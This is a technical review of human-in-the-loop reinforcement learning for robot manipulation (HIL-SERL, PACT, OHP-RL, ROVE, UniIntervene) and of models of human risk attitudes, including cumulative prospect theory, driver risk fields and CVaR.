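In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, the robot runs its current policy, an expert supplies the right action for the states it reaches, and the robot retrains on all the data collected so far. *UniIntervene++* describes the later HG-DAgger (2019) as letting the supervisor decide when to take over, then imitating what the supervisor did while in control.

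Both methods assume that the person's action is correct. Neither uses information about which attempts succeeded, so a robot cannot detect when the corrections it copies are slow or clumsy.

### Judging the correction by its outcome

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system for robot arms that also learns from a reward. An operator first steers the arm by hand for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task. A classifier learns to distinguish the two using camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The robot then gets a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.

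Then the robot practises while the operator watches with a 3D mouse that can move the arm in any direction. When the operator uses it, their action replaces the policy's. The system stores the robot's own steps in a second buffer and the operator's steps in both that buffer and the demonstration buffer. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer. If the demonstration buffer holds 1,000 steps and the other 10,000, the algorithm draws each step in the demonstration buffer ten times as often, so corrections still affect training when they are rare.

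The learning algorithm is off-policy, which means that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It fits a function called the critic to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from an action. For each stored step, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the action that the current policy would take there. The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher $Q$. The operator's action is therefore something to learn from, but the robot does not have to imitate it. If the robot finds a faster way, the critic comes to value it more highly, because $\gamma$ is below 1 and an earlier reward is worth more.

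Some of the results:

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 / 3.3 |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Fit a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
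| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | not reported |

For the first four tasks, the imitation baseline is HG-DAgger, with as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions. For Jenga, the baseline is trained only to copy 50 demonstrations. A person could not usefully intervene during the whipping motion in Jenga, so HIL-SERL learned that task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. Across all the tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, while HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial. Most tasks had 100 test trials, so the results are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% on those tasks.

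Luo and colleagues also trained the robot without takeovers, using 200 demonstrations instead. It still flipped an object in a pan in every trial, but it inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials and never fitted the dashboard. Without demonstrations or takeovers, it failed at all three tasks.

Luo and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against long takeovers that complete the task, because these make the critic overestimate values and can destabilise early training. Their results therefore come from operators who knew how the algorithm learns.

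### Blaming the steps before a takeover

When an operator rescues a robot from a mistake, the critic can learn to overvalue the mistake. Suppose a robot misaligns a block, the operator steps in, and the task succeeds 50 steps after the mistake. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the reward discounted back to the mistake is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, even if the robot would have failed on its own. The formula for $y$ partly guards against this because it uses the robot's own next action $a'$ instead of the operator's. But the robot never carries out that action at the moment of takeover, so the critic has to extrapolate its value from other actions, including the operator's.

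One remedy is to treat the takeover as a sign that something was already wrong. *UniIntervene++* describes a method called RLIF that gives a negative reward whenever an intervention begins. The supervisor has to recognise trouble, but the correction does not have to be nearly optimal. Sirius, which also uses takeovers as evidence of trust, gives zero weight in its imitation learning to a fixed number of robot steps before each takeover.

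*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to copy the operator's actions during a takeover and penalizes the steps that preceded it. The method freezes a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and trains a second network to add corrections to that policy's actions. During a takeover, the target for this network is the operator's action minus the frozen policy's action. The robot also loses 0.05 reward for its last step before the takeover, 0.03 for the step before that, and 0.018 for the one before that. Success earns 10, and only the first two takeovers in an episode bring penalties, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

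On an easy peg-in-hole task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and without copying it reached only 20%. Copying therefore mattered more than the penalties, at least on this task. This may be partly because the penalty window is only three steps long, or about 0.4 seconds at seven steps per second. That is hardly longer than a person's reaction time, so the action that alarmed the operator may have come before the window.

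*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tries to find the faulty stretch instead of assuming its length. Its system, PACT, learns from the demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. When estimated progress drops noticeably before a takeover, PACT marks the steps from the drop until progress recovers or the operator steps in. It then lowers the critic's targets for these steps. The reduction is about 5% of the full penalty at the start of the stretch, where the evidence of a fault is weaker, and the full penalty at the end.

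On five tasks, PACT raised the average success rate from HIL-SERL's 58.0% to 82.5% and cut the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. But PACT's correction may be too strong. On the marked stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15, and PACT's error was larger in four of the five tasks. Some underestimation is reasonable, because the observed returns include the operator's rescue, and nobody measured the return the robot would have obtained without it.

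HIL-SERL's 58% here is also far below the perfect scores that Luo and colleagues reported. In these tests, it never learned to route a cable, while Res-HIL reached 88% on that task with two cameras and 100% with three. Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 45 minutes of training, whereas Luo and colleagues had trained HIL-SERL for one to six hours. Such comparisons are better evidence of how quickly a method learns particular tasks than of how well it can eventually perform them.

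### Treating a takeover as a preference

A takeover can also count as a comparison between the person's action and the one it replaced. Proxy value propagation (2023), developed for driving, learns from such comparisons without a reward function. When a supervisor takes the wheel, the algorithm assigns a high value to their steering and a low value to the steering they overrode. The critic's usual updates then carry these values to earlier steps. For example, if the supervisor's action has a value of 1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the car would now steer as the supervisor did, then the action leading to that state has a value of 0.9, and the action before that 0.81.

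Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to robot arms with a success reward and tested it in *OHP-RL*. The adapted version pressed a bell in 100% of trials, pushed a ball to its target in 32% and moved a sandbag in 34%. They also ran HACO, an earlier driving method, without the success reward, and it succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of trials. Both methods were designed for very different tasks, so these results are weak evidence about driving. They do suggest that takeovers alone are a poor substitute for a success signal when one is available.

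Mo and colleagues' own method, OHP-RL, keeps the success reward and pulls the policy towards the human's action and away from the rejected one. It uses the distance between actions for this, without the Bradley-Terry formula. A learned gate between 0 and 1 sets how strong the pull is in each state. In states where someone intervened, training moves the gate towards

$$\beta = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_H) - Q(s,a_R)\big)$$

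where $a_H$ is the human's action, $a_R$ is what the robot's current policy would do, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. In states that the robot handles alone, training moves the gate towards 0. OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of trials with the bell, 70% with the ball and 68% with the sandbag, compared with 98%, 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL.

PACT compares the same two values but draws the opposite conclusion when they conflict with the takeover. Its penalty on the faulty stretch is

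$$\max\big(Q(s,a_R) - Q(s,a_H),\ 0\big)$$

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.8 to the robot's action and 0.6 to the human's. OHP-RL then relies less on the human, and its gate target falls to 0.45. PACT instead treats the difference as an error in the critic and lowers the critic's targets by up to 0.2. OHP-RL's response is correct if the operator stepped in for no good reason, and PACT's is correct if the critic's estimate is inflated, but neither method has independent evidence of which happened.

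The gate's target in OHP-RL also stays moderate in takeover states, between about 0.27 and 0.73, because a success reward of 1 keeps values roughly between 0 and 1. When Mo and colleagues replaced this target with a constant 0.5, the robot still pressed the bell every time, but took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. When they fixed the gate at 0.5 in every state, success fell to 76%. Most of the benefit on this task apparently came from learning where to apply human guidance rather than from comparing the two actions.

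### When the correction is poor

People control some robots poorly. *ROVE* (2026) studies a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, which an operator controls by moving their own body while wearing a virtual-reality headset. The operator has to match the robot's posture before taking over and can't feel what it touches. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull a hand back before making progress. HG-DAgger trained its policy to imitate these movements along with the useful ones, and the policy did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

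*ROVE* separates this adaptation phase from the recovery that follows, and places the penalty for the robot's failure at the end of adaptation instead of at the takeover, so the fumbling counts as part of the failure. With all other settings the same, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success at wiping a whiteboard from 65% to 50%. Each setting had 20 trials, so the difference is three trials.

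The method also needs to learn from a mixture of good and bad recoveries. An ordinary critic would predict their average. *ROVE* uses a loss that weights errors unequally:

$$L = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big|\,u^2$$

Here $u$ is the observed target minus the prediction, and $\mathbf{1}\{u<0\}$ is 1 when the prediction was too high and 0 otherwise. If half the recoveries from some position are worth −100 and half −20, $\tau = 0.5$ gives the average, −60, and $\tau = 0.9$ gives −28. With a high $\tau$, the critic therefore estimates roughly what a good recovery achieves, and the robot learns to favour actions with high estimates. Over three rounds of practice and intervention, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

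OHP-RL was tested with a different kind of imperfect correction. In the sandbag task, operators moved the arm away from danger without bringing it closer to the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of a rival method that partly imitates the operator fell from 66% to 30%. After such a takeover, a preference for safety over danger is still valid, but the operator's movement is not a good one to copy.

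### Automating the supervisor

All these methods need someone to watch the robot. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao et al., 2026) uses software to do most of that job. The system estimates from camera images how close the robot is to success and steps in when this estimate stops rising for a while. A brief dip doesn't trigger it, because careful work such as lining up a plug often involves one. The system then searches its memory of past interventions for a similar situation, picks a promising state that the earlier attempt later reached, and steers the robot towards it. A person remains available to handle whatever the software can't resolve.

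Deng and colleagues report that UniIntervene had 8.6% higher success and 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, both in relative terms. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. With 20 test episodes on each of five tasks, the gain in success could easily be due to chance. In *UniIntervene++*, a follow-up by an overlapping team with some different tasks, UniIntervene and HIL-SERL both had a success rate of 83.7%, but human control again fell, from 54.0% to 18.8%.

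The software uses value estimates to decide when help is needed. Deng and colleagues note that it will step in too early or too late if these estimates are wrong, and that its memory may not help with new kinds of failure. It also relies on estimates that it learned before training and does not update as the robot improves. *UniIntervene++* therefore makes the robot work unassisted from time to time and gives it more control as its performance improves. The average success rate was 89.7%, with people in control for 0.8% of steps.

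### Trusting and distrustful supervisors

People also intervene when the robot is right. Suppose 20 of a robot's 100 actions are bad, and a trusting supervisor and a distrustful one each stop 80% of the bad actions. The trusting supervisor also stops 10% of the good actions, and the distrustful one stops 50%.

| | Trusting | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions stopped | 16 | 16 |
| Good actions stopped | 8 | 40 |
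| Chance that a stopped action was bad | 67% | 29% |
| Chance that an action let through was bad | 5% | 9% |

A method that counts every intervention as an error would estimate the robot's error rate at 24% under one supervisor and 56% under the other. More data from the distrustful supervisor would not help, because the method would still penalise every action that supervisor stops, and most of those are good. The problem also grows as the robot improves. If only 5% of the robot's actions are bad, then 30% of the actions stopped by the trusting supervisor would be bad, compared with 8% of those stopped by the distrustful one.

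This problem is worst when training penalises takeovers, because the policy learns to avoid whatever makes its supervisor nervous, whether or not it is dangerous. Copying a needless correction does less harm, because the correction may still be a good way to do the task. HIL-SERL doesn't penalise takeovers, but each one reduces the experience the policy can learn from. If someone always takes the wine glass out of the robot's reach, the robot never learns whether it could have carried it.

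Fatigue also distorts the record. If the trusting supervisor gets tired and stops only 40% of the bad actions, interventions fall from 24 to 16 per 100 actions even though the robot has not improved. A falling intervention rate can mean that the robot is improving, or that the supervisor has become more trusting or less attentive. Luo and colleagues and several of their successors present it as a sign of improvement, but success without help is a safer measure. The rate can also vary a lot for the same method. HIL-SERL wiped a whiteboard with 85% success on the same model of arm in both *UniIntervene* and *UniIntervene++*, but people controlled 30.5% of the steps in one study and 63.1% in the other. Differences between the set-ups, as well as between the operators, may explain this.

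If the supervisor's habits were known, the learner could use Bayes' rule to weight each takeover by the probability that the stopped action was bad. Learning those habits requires some evidence about what would have happened without the takeover, for example from letting the robot finish doubtful actions when failure would do little harm.

None of the methods tested in these studies models the supervisor's trust or fatigue as changing over time. Sirius discounts the same number of steps before each takeover. ROVE accounts for how clumsily people take over but not for their reasons. MILE comes closer, modelling the decision to intervene as dependent on what the expert expects the robot to do. Those expectations matter because interventions vary measurably with trust.

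## Predicting what people choose under risk

A supervisor who expects the robot to clear the wine glass successfully 90% of the time still has to decide whether those odds are good enough. Under the noisy-rational model they are, because they exceed the 75% threshold for the glass. Many people want better odds than that before they risk a loss, and a robot that ignores this will mistake their caution for distrust.

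### Cumulative prospect theory

The standard model of how people weigh chances and losses is the one that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. In their model, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually how things stand before the choice. A gain or loss of $x$ has the subjective value

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

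The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how people become less sensitive to changes farther from the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for both was 0.88, so winning \$200 is worth 1.84 times as much as winning \$100. The factor $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, and its median estimate was 2.25. In one of their questions, people accepted an even chance of losing \$100 only if they could otherwise win about \$202.

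People also distort probabilities. For a gamble with a single prize, the prize gets the weight

$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

and losses get a weight $w^-(p)$ with the same formula but the exponent $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$ (which has nothing to do with the discount factor here). With the median estimates, $\gamma = 0.61$ and $\delta = 0.69$, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, an even chance 0.42 and a 95% chance 0.79. People therefore overweight unlikely outcomes and underweight likely ones.

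When a gamble has several outcomes, the weight of each depends on its rank:

$$\pi^+(x) = w^+(\text{chance of } x \text{ or better}) - w^+(\text{chance of better than } x)$$

For losses, "worse" replaces "better" and $w^-$ replaces $w^+$. The value of the gamble is the sum of $\pi(x)\,v(x)$ over its outcomes. This use of cumulative probabilities gives the theory its name and fixes a fault in the original 1979 version, which transformed each probability separately. Under that version, an even chance of \$6 would get a weight of 0.42. If three faces of a die instead paid \$6.00, \$5.99 and \$5.98, each prize would get a weight of 0.24, or 0.72 in total, so this gamble would be valued much more highly even though it is slightly worse.

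Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the weights with a game in which you roll a die and win that many dollars if the number is even or lose that many if it is odd. On average you gain 50 cents. With their median parameters, the \$6 prize gets a weight of 0.24, the \$4 prize 0.10 and the \$2 prize 0.08, although each has a probability of one in six. The losses of \$5, \$3 and \$1 get 0.23, 0.12 and 0.10. The gains contribute 1.6 and the losses −3.1, so the game is worth −1.4 and a typical person would decline it.

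The medians come from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Typically, they valued a 5% chance of winning \$100 at \$14 and a 95% chance of winning it at only \$78. They would accept a sure loss of \$8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing \$100, but when the chance of losing \$100 was 95%, they would gamble rather than accept a sure loss of more than \$84. So people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. This fourfold pattern held for 22 of the 25 students. Individual answers were noisy, though, and valuations of the same gamble in successive sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average.

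Tversky and Kahneman recommend their weighting formula for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. This is a problem for robotics, where accidents should be much rarer than 5%. For a loss with a chance of one in a thousand, the formula gives a weight more than eight times the true probability, but a bystander may ignore the risk entirely.

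### Adding risk to the noisy-rational model

Kwon and colleagues keep the noisy-rational formula but replace the expected reward $R(a)$ of each action with its prospect-theory value:

$$R^{\text{CPT}}(a) = \sum_i \bar\pi_i\, v(R_i(a))$$

$R_i(a)$ is the reward if action $a$ has its $i$-th possible consequence. The bar marks weights that have been rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the weights may not add up to 1 when a gamble mixes gains and losses (in the die game they add up to 0.87). The coefficient $\theta$ still accounts for slips, while the other parameters describe systematic tendencies to seek or avoid risk.

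For the wine glass, the 1992 medians raise the required chance of success from 75% to about 94%. Suppose the robot is again undecided between the trusting person (90%) and the doubtful one (60%), but this time the person takes the glass. With $\theta = 1$, the original formula lowers the robot's belief that the person is trusting from 0.5 to 0.14. The prospect-theory version lowers it only to 0.41, because a trusting person would probably have taken the glass too. In preliminary experiments for *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that leaving risk aversion out of a model can also distort estimates of what people want.

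In their first study, Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car when the light ahead turns yellow. Drivers who stop are late and pay a fine, while those who accelerate pay \$500 if the light turns red, which happens 5% of the time in the low-risk version and 95% in the high-risk version. Some questions had an eight-second limit. Accelerating was the better choice at low risk, yet most participants stopped in every version. A possible reason is that, under the 1992 medians, a 5% chance of a \$500 ticket is as unattractive as a certain loss of about \$41, even though it costs \$25 on average. A driver facing a late fine between those amounts would therefore stop.

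Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the answers and compared each model's predicted shares of stopping and accelerating with the actual shares, using the logarithm of the KL divergence (lower is better). The risk-aware model scored −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. All of the advantage came from the low-risk questions. At high risk, where stopping was the better choice, the models did not differ significantly. When the expected rewards were far apart, 93% of choices were optimal, so a robot mainly needs the risk-aware model when the expected rewards are close.

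In the second study, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Of 50 people who answered online, 84% chose the stable tower. The noisy-rational model scored −1.3 on these answers (lower is better), about the same as predicting every choice with a coin toss. It can't fit the answers any better when most people choose the option with the lower expected reward. The risk-aware model scored −8.7, an almost perfect fit.

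Ten people then worked with the actual robot. After ten practice trials, each built one tower with a robot that used the noisy-rational model and one with a robot that used the risk-aware model. The noisy-rational model predicted that people would build the unstable tower, and the robot chose which cup to reach for based on that prediction. But people built the stable tower in 75% of trials, so the robot often got in their way. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also felt more efficient, though their preference for working with it was just short of statistical significance. The risk-aware robot predicts that people will avoid risk, but it maximises its own reward in the ordinary way, unlike the agents in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025), which themselves maximise a prospect-theory value.

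### What the fitted parameters contribute

It would be easy to conclude that prospect theory predicted the stable tower, but with the 1992 medians it predicts the unstable one. The table applies these medians to three choices that Kwon and colleagues discuss. (The calculations are not theirs.)

| Choice | Average of the gamble | Value of the gamble | Value of the sure option | What most people chose |
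|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$100, or an 80% chance of \$130 | 104 | 44.0 | 57.5 | Sure option |
| 20 points, or a 20% chance of 105 | 21 | 15.7 | 14.0 | Sure option |
| 2 points, or a 5% chance of 25 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Gamble |

For the cups, $105^{0.88} \approx 60.1$ and $w^+(0.2) \approx 0.26$, so the unstable tower has a value of about 15.7, while the stable one has a value of $20^{0.88} \approx 14.0$. Adjusting $\theta$ can't reverse this order. With $\theta = 1$, the model predicts that 85% of people will build the unstable tower, but 84% chose the stable one.

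The prediction therefore depends on the fitted parameters, and more than one set of values fits. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.88 to 0.5 makes the stable tower more attractive, and with $\theta = 0.92$ the model predicts that 84% will build it. Keeping $\alpha$ at 0.88, removing the distortion of probabilities and setting $\theta$ to 0.85 also gives 84%, so data from this one choice can't show which fit is right. The second fit needs nothing specific to prospect theory, because economists had long explained caution by assuming that each additional dollar is worth a little less.

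The third choice in the table comes from a maze game in the paper's appendix, which is a better test. Seventeen people played two mazes without knowing for certain which of two sets of rewards applied. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each person's behaviour in one maze and used them to predict that person's behaviour in the other. The risk-aware model predicted better, by a statistically significant margin. Twelve people went for a 5% chance of 25 points, while 15 passed up a slightly larger reward that came with a 5% chance of losing 10. The 1992 medians predict both majority choices, but both of the fits above that reproduce the cup result predict that most people would refuse the 5% chance of 25. These were different people in a different task, but parameters fitted to one task may predict choices in another poorly.

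In the two main studies, by contrast, Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same answers they had fitted them to. The risk-aware model has six parameters and the noisy-rational model has one, so the risk-aware model will usually fit more closely even if nothing it has learned carries over to new choices. In a simulation it fitted both reckless and cautious drivers, so a robot couldn't infer from the model's form alone which kind to expect. The reported significance tests don't show whether the advantage carries over either. The test for the 50 people online has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 sets of parameters drawn for each model, not the number of participants. The laboratory study does measure a practical benefit, but a robot that only counted which tower people built during practice would have reached for the same cup.

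Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with little data could overfit, that it must know the rewards and probabilities its partner faces, and that all their tasks except the mazes consist of a single choice. The model's predictions also depend on an assumed reference point. A driver who hopes to return the car on time sees both the late fine and the ticket as losses. One who has already accepted the late fine may see accelerating as a chance to win the money back, and the model will predict a different choice. Tversky and Kahneman had no formal theory of how people frame a choice, so the robot's programmer has to guess the reference point.

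### Described and experienced odds

The students in the 1992 study read their odds off a screen, whereas people who work next to a robot mostly learn how often it fails by watching it. People tend to overweight a rare event when they read its probability, but often act as if it were rarer than it is when they learn from their own observations. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

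Part of the reason is that small samples often contain no rare events. If a robot drops one glass in fifty, about two thirds of people who watch it clear twenty glasses will see no accident. Likewise, someone who tries the unstable tower five times has a one-in-three chance of never seeing it stand. Kwon and colleagues' online participants learned the odds for this tower from five videos, only one of which showed a success, and those in the laboratory learned from practice. Learning from experience may be why participants gave the 20% chance less weight than the 1992 medians do, but this can't be confirmed because nobody in the study made the same choice from stated odds.

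The yellow-light study varied how participants learned the odds. Some questions gave a 5% chance of a red light, while others gave the number of previous cars that had accelerated and met a red light, 19 out of 380. Most people stopped either way. But a tally of other drivers is still a description, and reading it is quite different from running the light a few times without consequences.

In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had ten participants hold a handle connected to a robot and try to reach a target within half a second. The robot either helped or pushed the handle sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each reach, participants chose whether to relax or make the effort to brace against a push.

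Five people braced almost regardless of the odds. The other five braced more often as a push became more likely, typically in fewer than 10% of reaches when its probability was 10% and in more than 90% when it was 90%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a distorted perception of probability, broadly in line with prospect theory. But the 1992 weights distort probabilities in the opposite direction, overstating small ones and understating large ones. The result can also be explained without any distortion. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure is worth −1 and the effort of bracing subtracts 1, so that bracing is the better choice when a push is more likely than not. A noisy-rational person with $\theta = 4$ who perceives the odds perfectly will then brace 4% of the time at 10% and 96% of the time at 90%.

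A plain logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the choices, did about as well as Lin and colleagues' prospect-theory model. The prospect-theory model had four parameters to fit to choices at five probabilities, and its probability-weighting parameters changed considerably with the starting values of the fit. Participants' comments afterwards may be more informative. One explained, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance", and some said they went by what had happened in previous trials. These comments describe trust and experience, but in a model that takes the displayed probability as its input, both would appear as the person's attitude to risk.

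### Risk as a field over the road

Prospect theory also needs a list of possible outcomes, which a driver in traffic doesn't have. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, instead compute perceived risk from the layout of the road. They lay a grid over the scene and assign a loss to every point, such as 0 for the driver's own lane, 500 for the area beyond its edge and 2,500 for another car. They multiply each loss by the driver's risk field, which represents how strongly the driver believes they might end up at that point, and add the results. This applies the product of loss and probability that Wagner and colleagues use to each point in the scene.

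The field follows the path the car will take if the driver holds the wheel still. At a distance $s$ along this path and $d$ to the side of it, its strength is

$$z = q\,(s - vT)^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = (m + k|\phi|)\,s + c$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\phi$ the steering angle, and $T$ how far ahead the driver looks, estimated at 3.5 seconds. The field ends at the distance $vT$. The constants $q$, $m$, $k$ and $c$ set its height and width, with separate values of $k$ for the inside and outside of a bend. With the fitted value of $q = 0.0064$, the field 30 metres straight ahead has a strength of 0.16 at a speed of 10 metres per second and 10.2 at 20 metres per second, so doubling the speed makes an obstacle there count 64 times as much. These strengths can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities, and they are meaningful only relative to the driver's risk threshold.

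The modelled driver keeps the total risk below a threshold rather than minimising it. While the total is below the threshold, the car speeds up towards the driver's preferred speed. When the total is too high, the model searches for a steering angle that brings it just below the threshold, and brakes if there is none. As a result, the car wanders within its lane as people do, instead of tracking the centre line. The model also slows down on narrow roads, where the field extends past the edges, and in tight bends, where steering widens the field.

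Kolekar and colleagues estimated the parameters from one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulator ten times normally and ten times in a sporty manner. For the sporty style, they kept the field the same but raised the threshold from 3,000 to 5,200 and increased the desired speed and acceleration. They then compared the model with published studies of seven situations, including bends, narrow lanes, parked cars, overtaking and oncoming traffic. The model mostly reproduced the direction of the effects. For example, it cut corners more in tighter bends, moved away from parked cars and kept a nearly constant time gap to the car in front. Using one set of parameters across so many situations is a harder test than refitting the model for each one, but matching only the direction of an effect is easy. The comparison provides little evidence about whether the model gets the size of the effects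 right or describes drivers other than the volunteer.

The model also makes some mistakes that no driver would. After overtaking, the car doesn't fully return to its lane, because the model assigns almost no risk to an empty oncoming lane. Kolekar and colleagues also expect the car to speed up at a junction, where there is more open road. The field represents uncertainty about the driver's own movements but not about what others will do. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* addresses this in a simple merging scenario by giving each of two drivers a risk threshold and a belief about the other's plans. The modelled drivers then keep safe gaps that grow with speed, although nobody programmed them to.

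A model can reproduce people's driving without matching the risk they feel, especially as passengers. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 141,628 ratings of felt risk from 2,164 people, who watched clips of an automated car on a motorway and rated the most dangerous moment in each. The clips covered 105 scripted events. Two clips had similar peak ratings, 5.4 and 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the estimated average risk was 5.4 in the first, where the car followed another closely throughout, and 2.8 in the second, where a car ahead braked briefly.

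He and colleagues reconstructed how risk rose and fell by assuming that each manoeuvre adds a bump to the risk curve. They took the shape of the bumps from a simulator study in which 25 people had reported risk continuously. In nine simulator events held out for testing, curves reconstructed from the peaks alone differed from the continuous reports by 0.29 points on average. They then tried to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements. On events not used for fitting, a neural network had an average error of 0.51 points. PCAD, a physics-based model, had an error of 1.62 points, and the driver's risk field had an error of 2.12, although He and colleagues had recalibrated both on the events used to fit the network.

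The field was at a disadvantage because Kolekar and colleagues designed it for someone steering their own car and it covers only the road ahead, while many of the clips show vehicles merging. The network was also more flexible, and its target was a reconstruction with a particular shape built in. Even so, an error of two points on a ten-point scale is large. One explanation might be that people attend to different things as a situation develops. The network relied more on braking and closing speed while risk was rising, and more on distance and the car's own speed once risk was falling. A formula with fixed weights cannot shift its emphasis like this, though the finding describes the network and only indirectly the people whose ratings it learned from.

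Some recent work on robots uses "risk perception" to mean a robot's estimate of the risk it poses, rather than a person's perception of risk. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) has a humanoid robot estimate its own chance $P$ of causing an accident from warning signs such as a slipping foot, and defines trust as $1 - P$, the robot's confidence in itself. This may be useful for deciding when the robot should slow down, but it doesn't predict what a person nearby will do. A worker may jump back from a robot that has correctly estimated its chance of falling at 1%, or stand calmly under one that is about to fall.

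## Training agents on human attitudes to risk

Kwon and colleagues' robot for the cup game predicted that its partner would avoid risk, but it still maximised its own average reward. An agent can also adopt a person's attitude to risk as its own objective, so that it turns down the gambles the person would turn down. Someone must first decide whether that attitude is a good one to act on, whereas prediction only requires that people have it.

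Suppose the owner of the wine glass doesn't want the robot to touch it, and she would bear the loss if it broke. If she knows that the robot drops one glass in fifty and still objects, the robot has good reason to leave the glass alone, even if carrying it has the higher expected reward. But if she believes that it drops two in five, and would change her mind if she learned the true figure, a robot that adopts her caution copies a mistake. It should still predict her caution, because she will grab the glass even if her estimate is wrong. Adopting a person's attitude to risk is also harder to defend when other people bear the risk, as when a driver who is happy with a short gap endangers the people in the car ahead.

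In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) argue for imitating people because people pay attention to rare disasters and treat losses differently from gains, while agents trained on average reward do neither. They concede that human decisions have known flaws, so imitation may only be a step toward something better.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Suppose a policy returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Its mean return is 4.5, so an ordinary agent prefers it to a policy that always returns 0. A more cautious agent can use the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. With $\alpha = 0.1$, half of the worst cases return −100 and half return 10, so the CVaR is −45. With $\alpha = 1$ it equals the mean, and at $\alpha = 0.55$ it is 0, so the agent prefers the safe policy for any smaller $\alpha$.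 The general formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_b \Big\{ b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - X,\,0)\big] \Big\}$$

where $X$ is the return and $b$ a threshold. In the example the best threshold is 10. The average shortfall below it is $0.05 \times 110 = 5.5$, which gives $10 - 5.5/0.1 = -45$.

An ordinary average also gives −45 if we first raise the probability of the bad outcome from 0.05 to 0.5. This works for every coherent risk measure, the family to which CVaR belongs. For costs, where higher is worse, a coherent measure meets four conditions:

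- A policy that never costs more than another, whatever happens, is not riskier.
- Adding a certain cost raises the risk by exactly that cost.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

By a theorem from mathematical finance, any such measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. A person whose envelope contains only the true distribution is risk-neutral, while someone whose envelope contains every distribution considers only the worst outcome.

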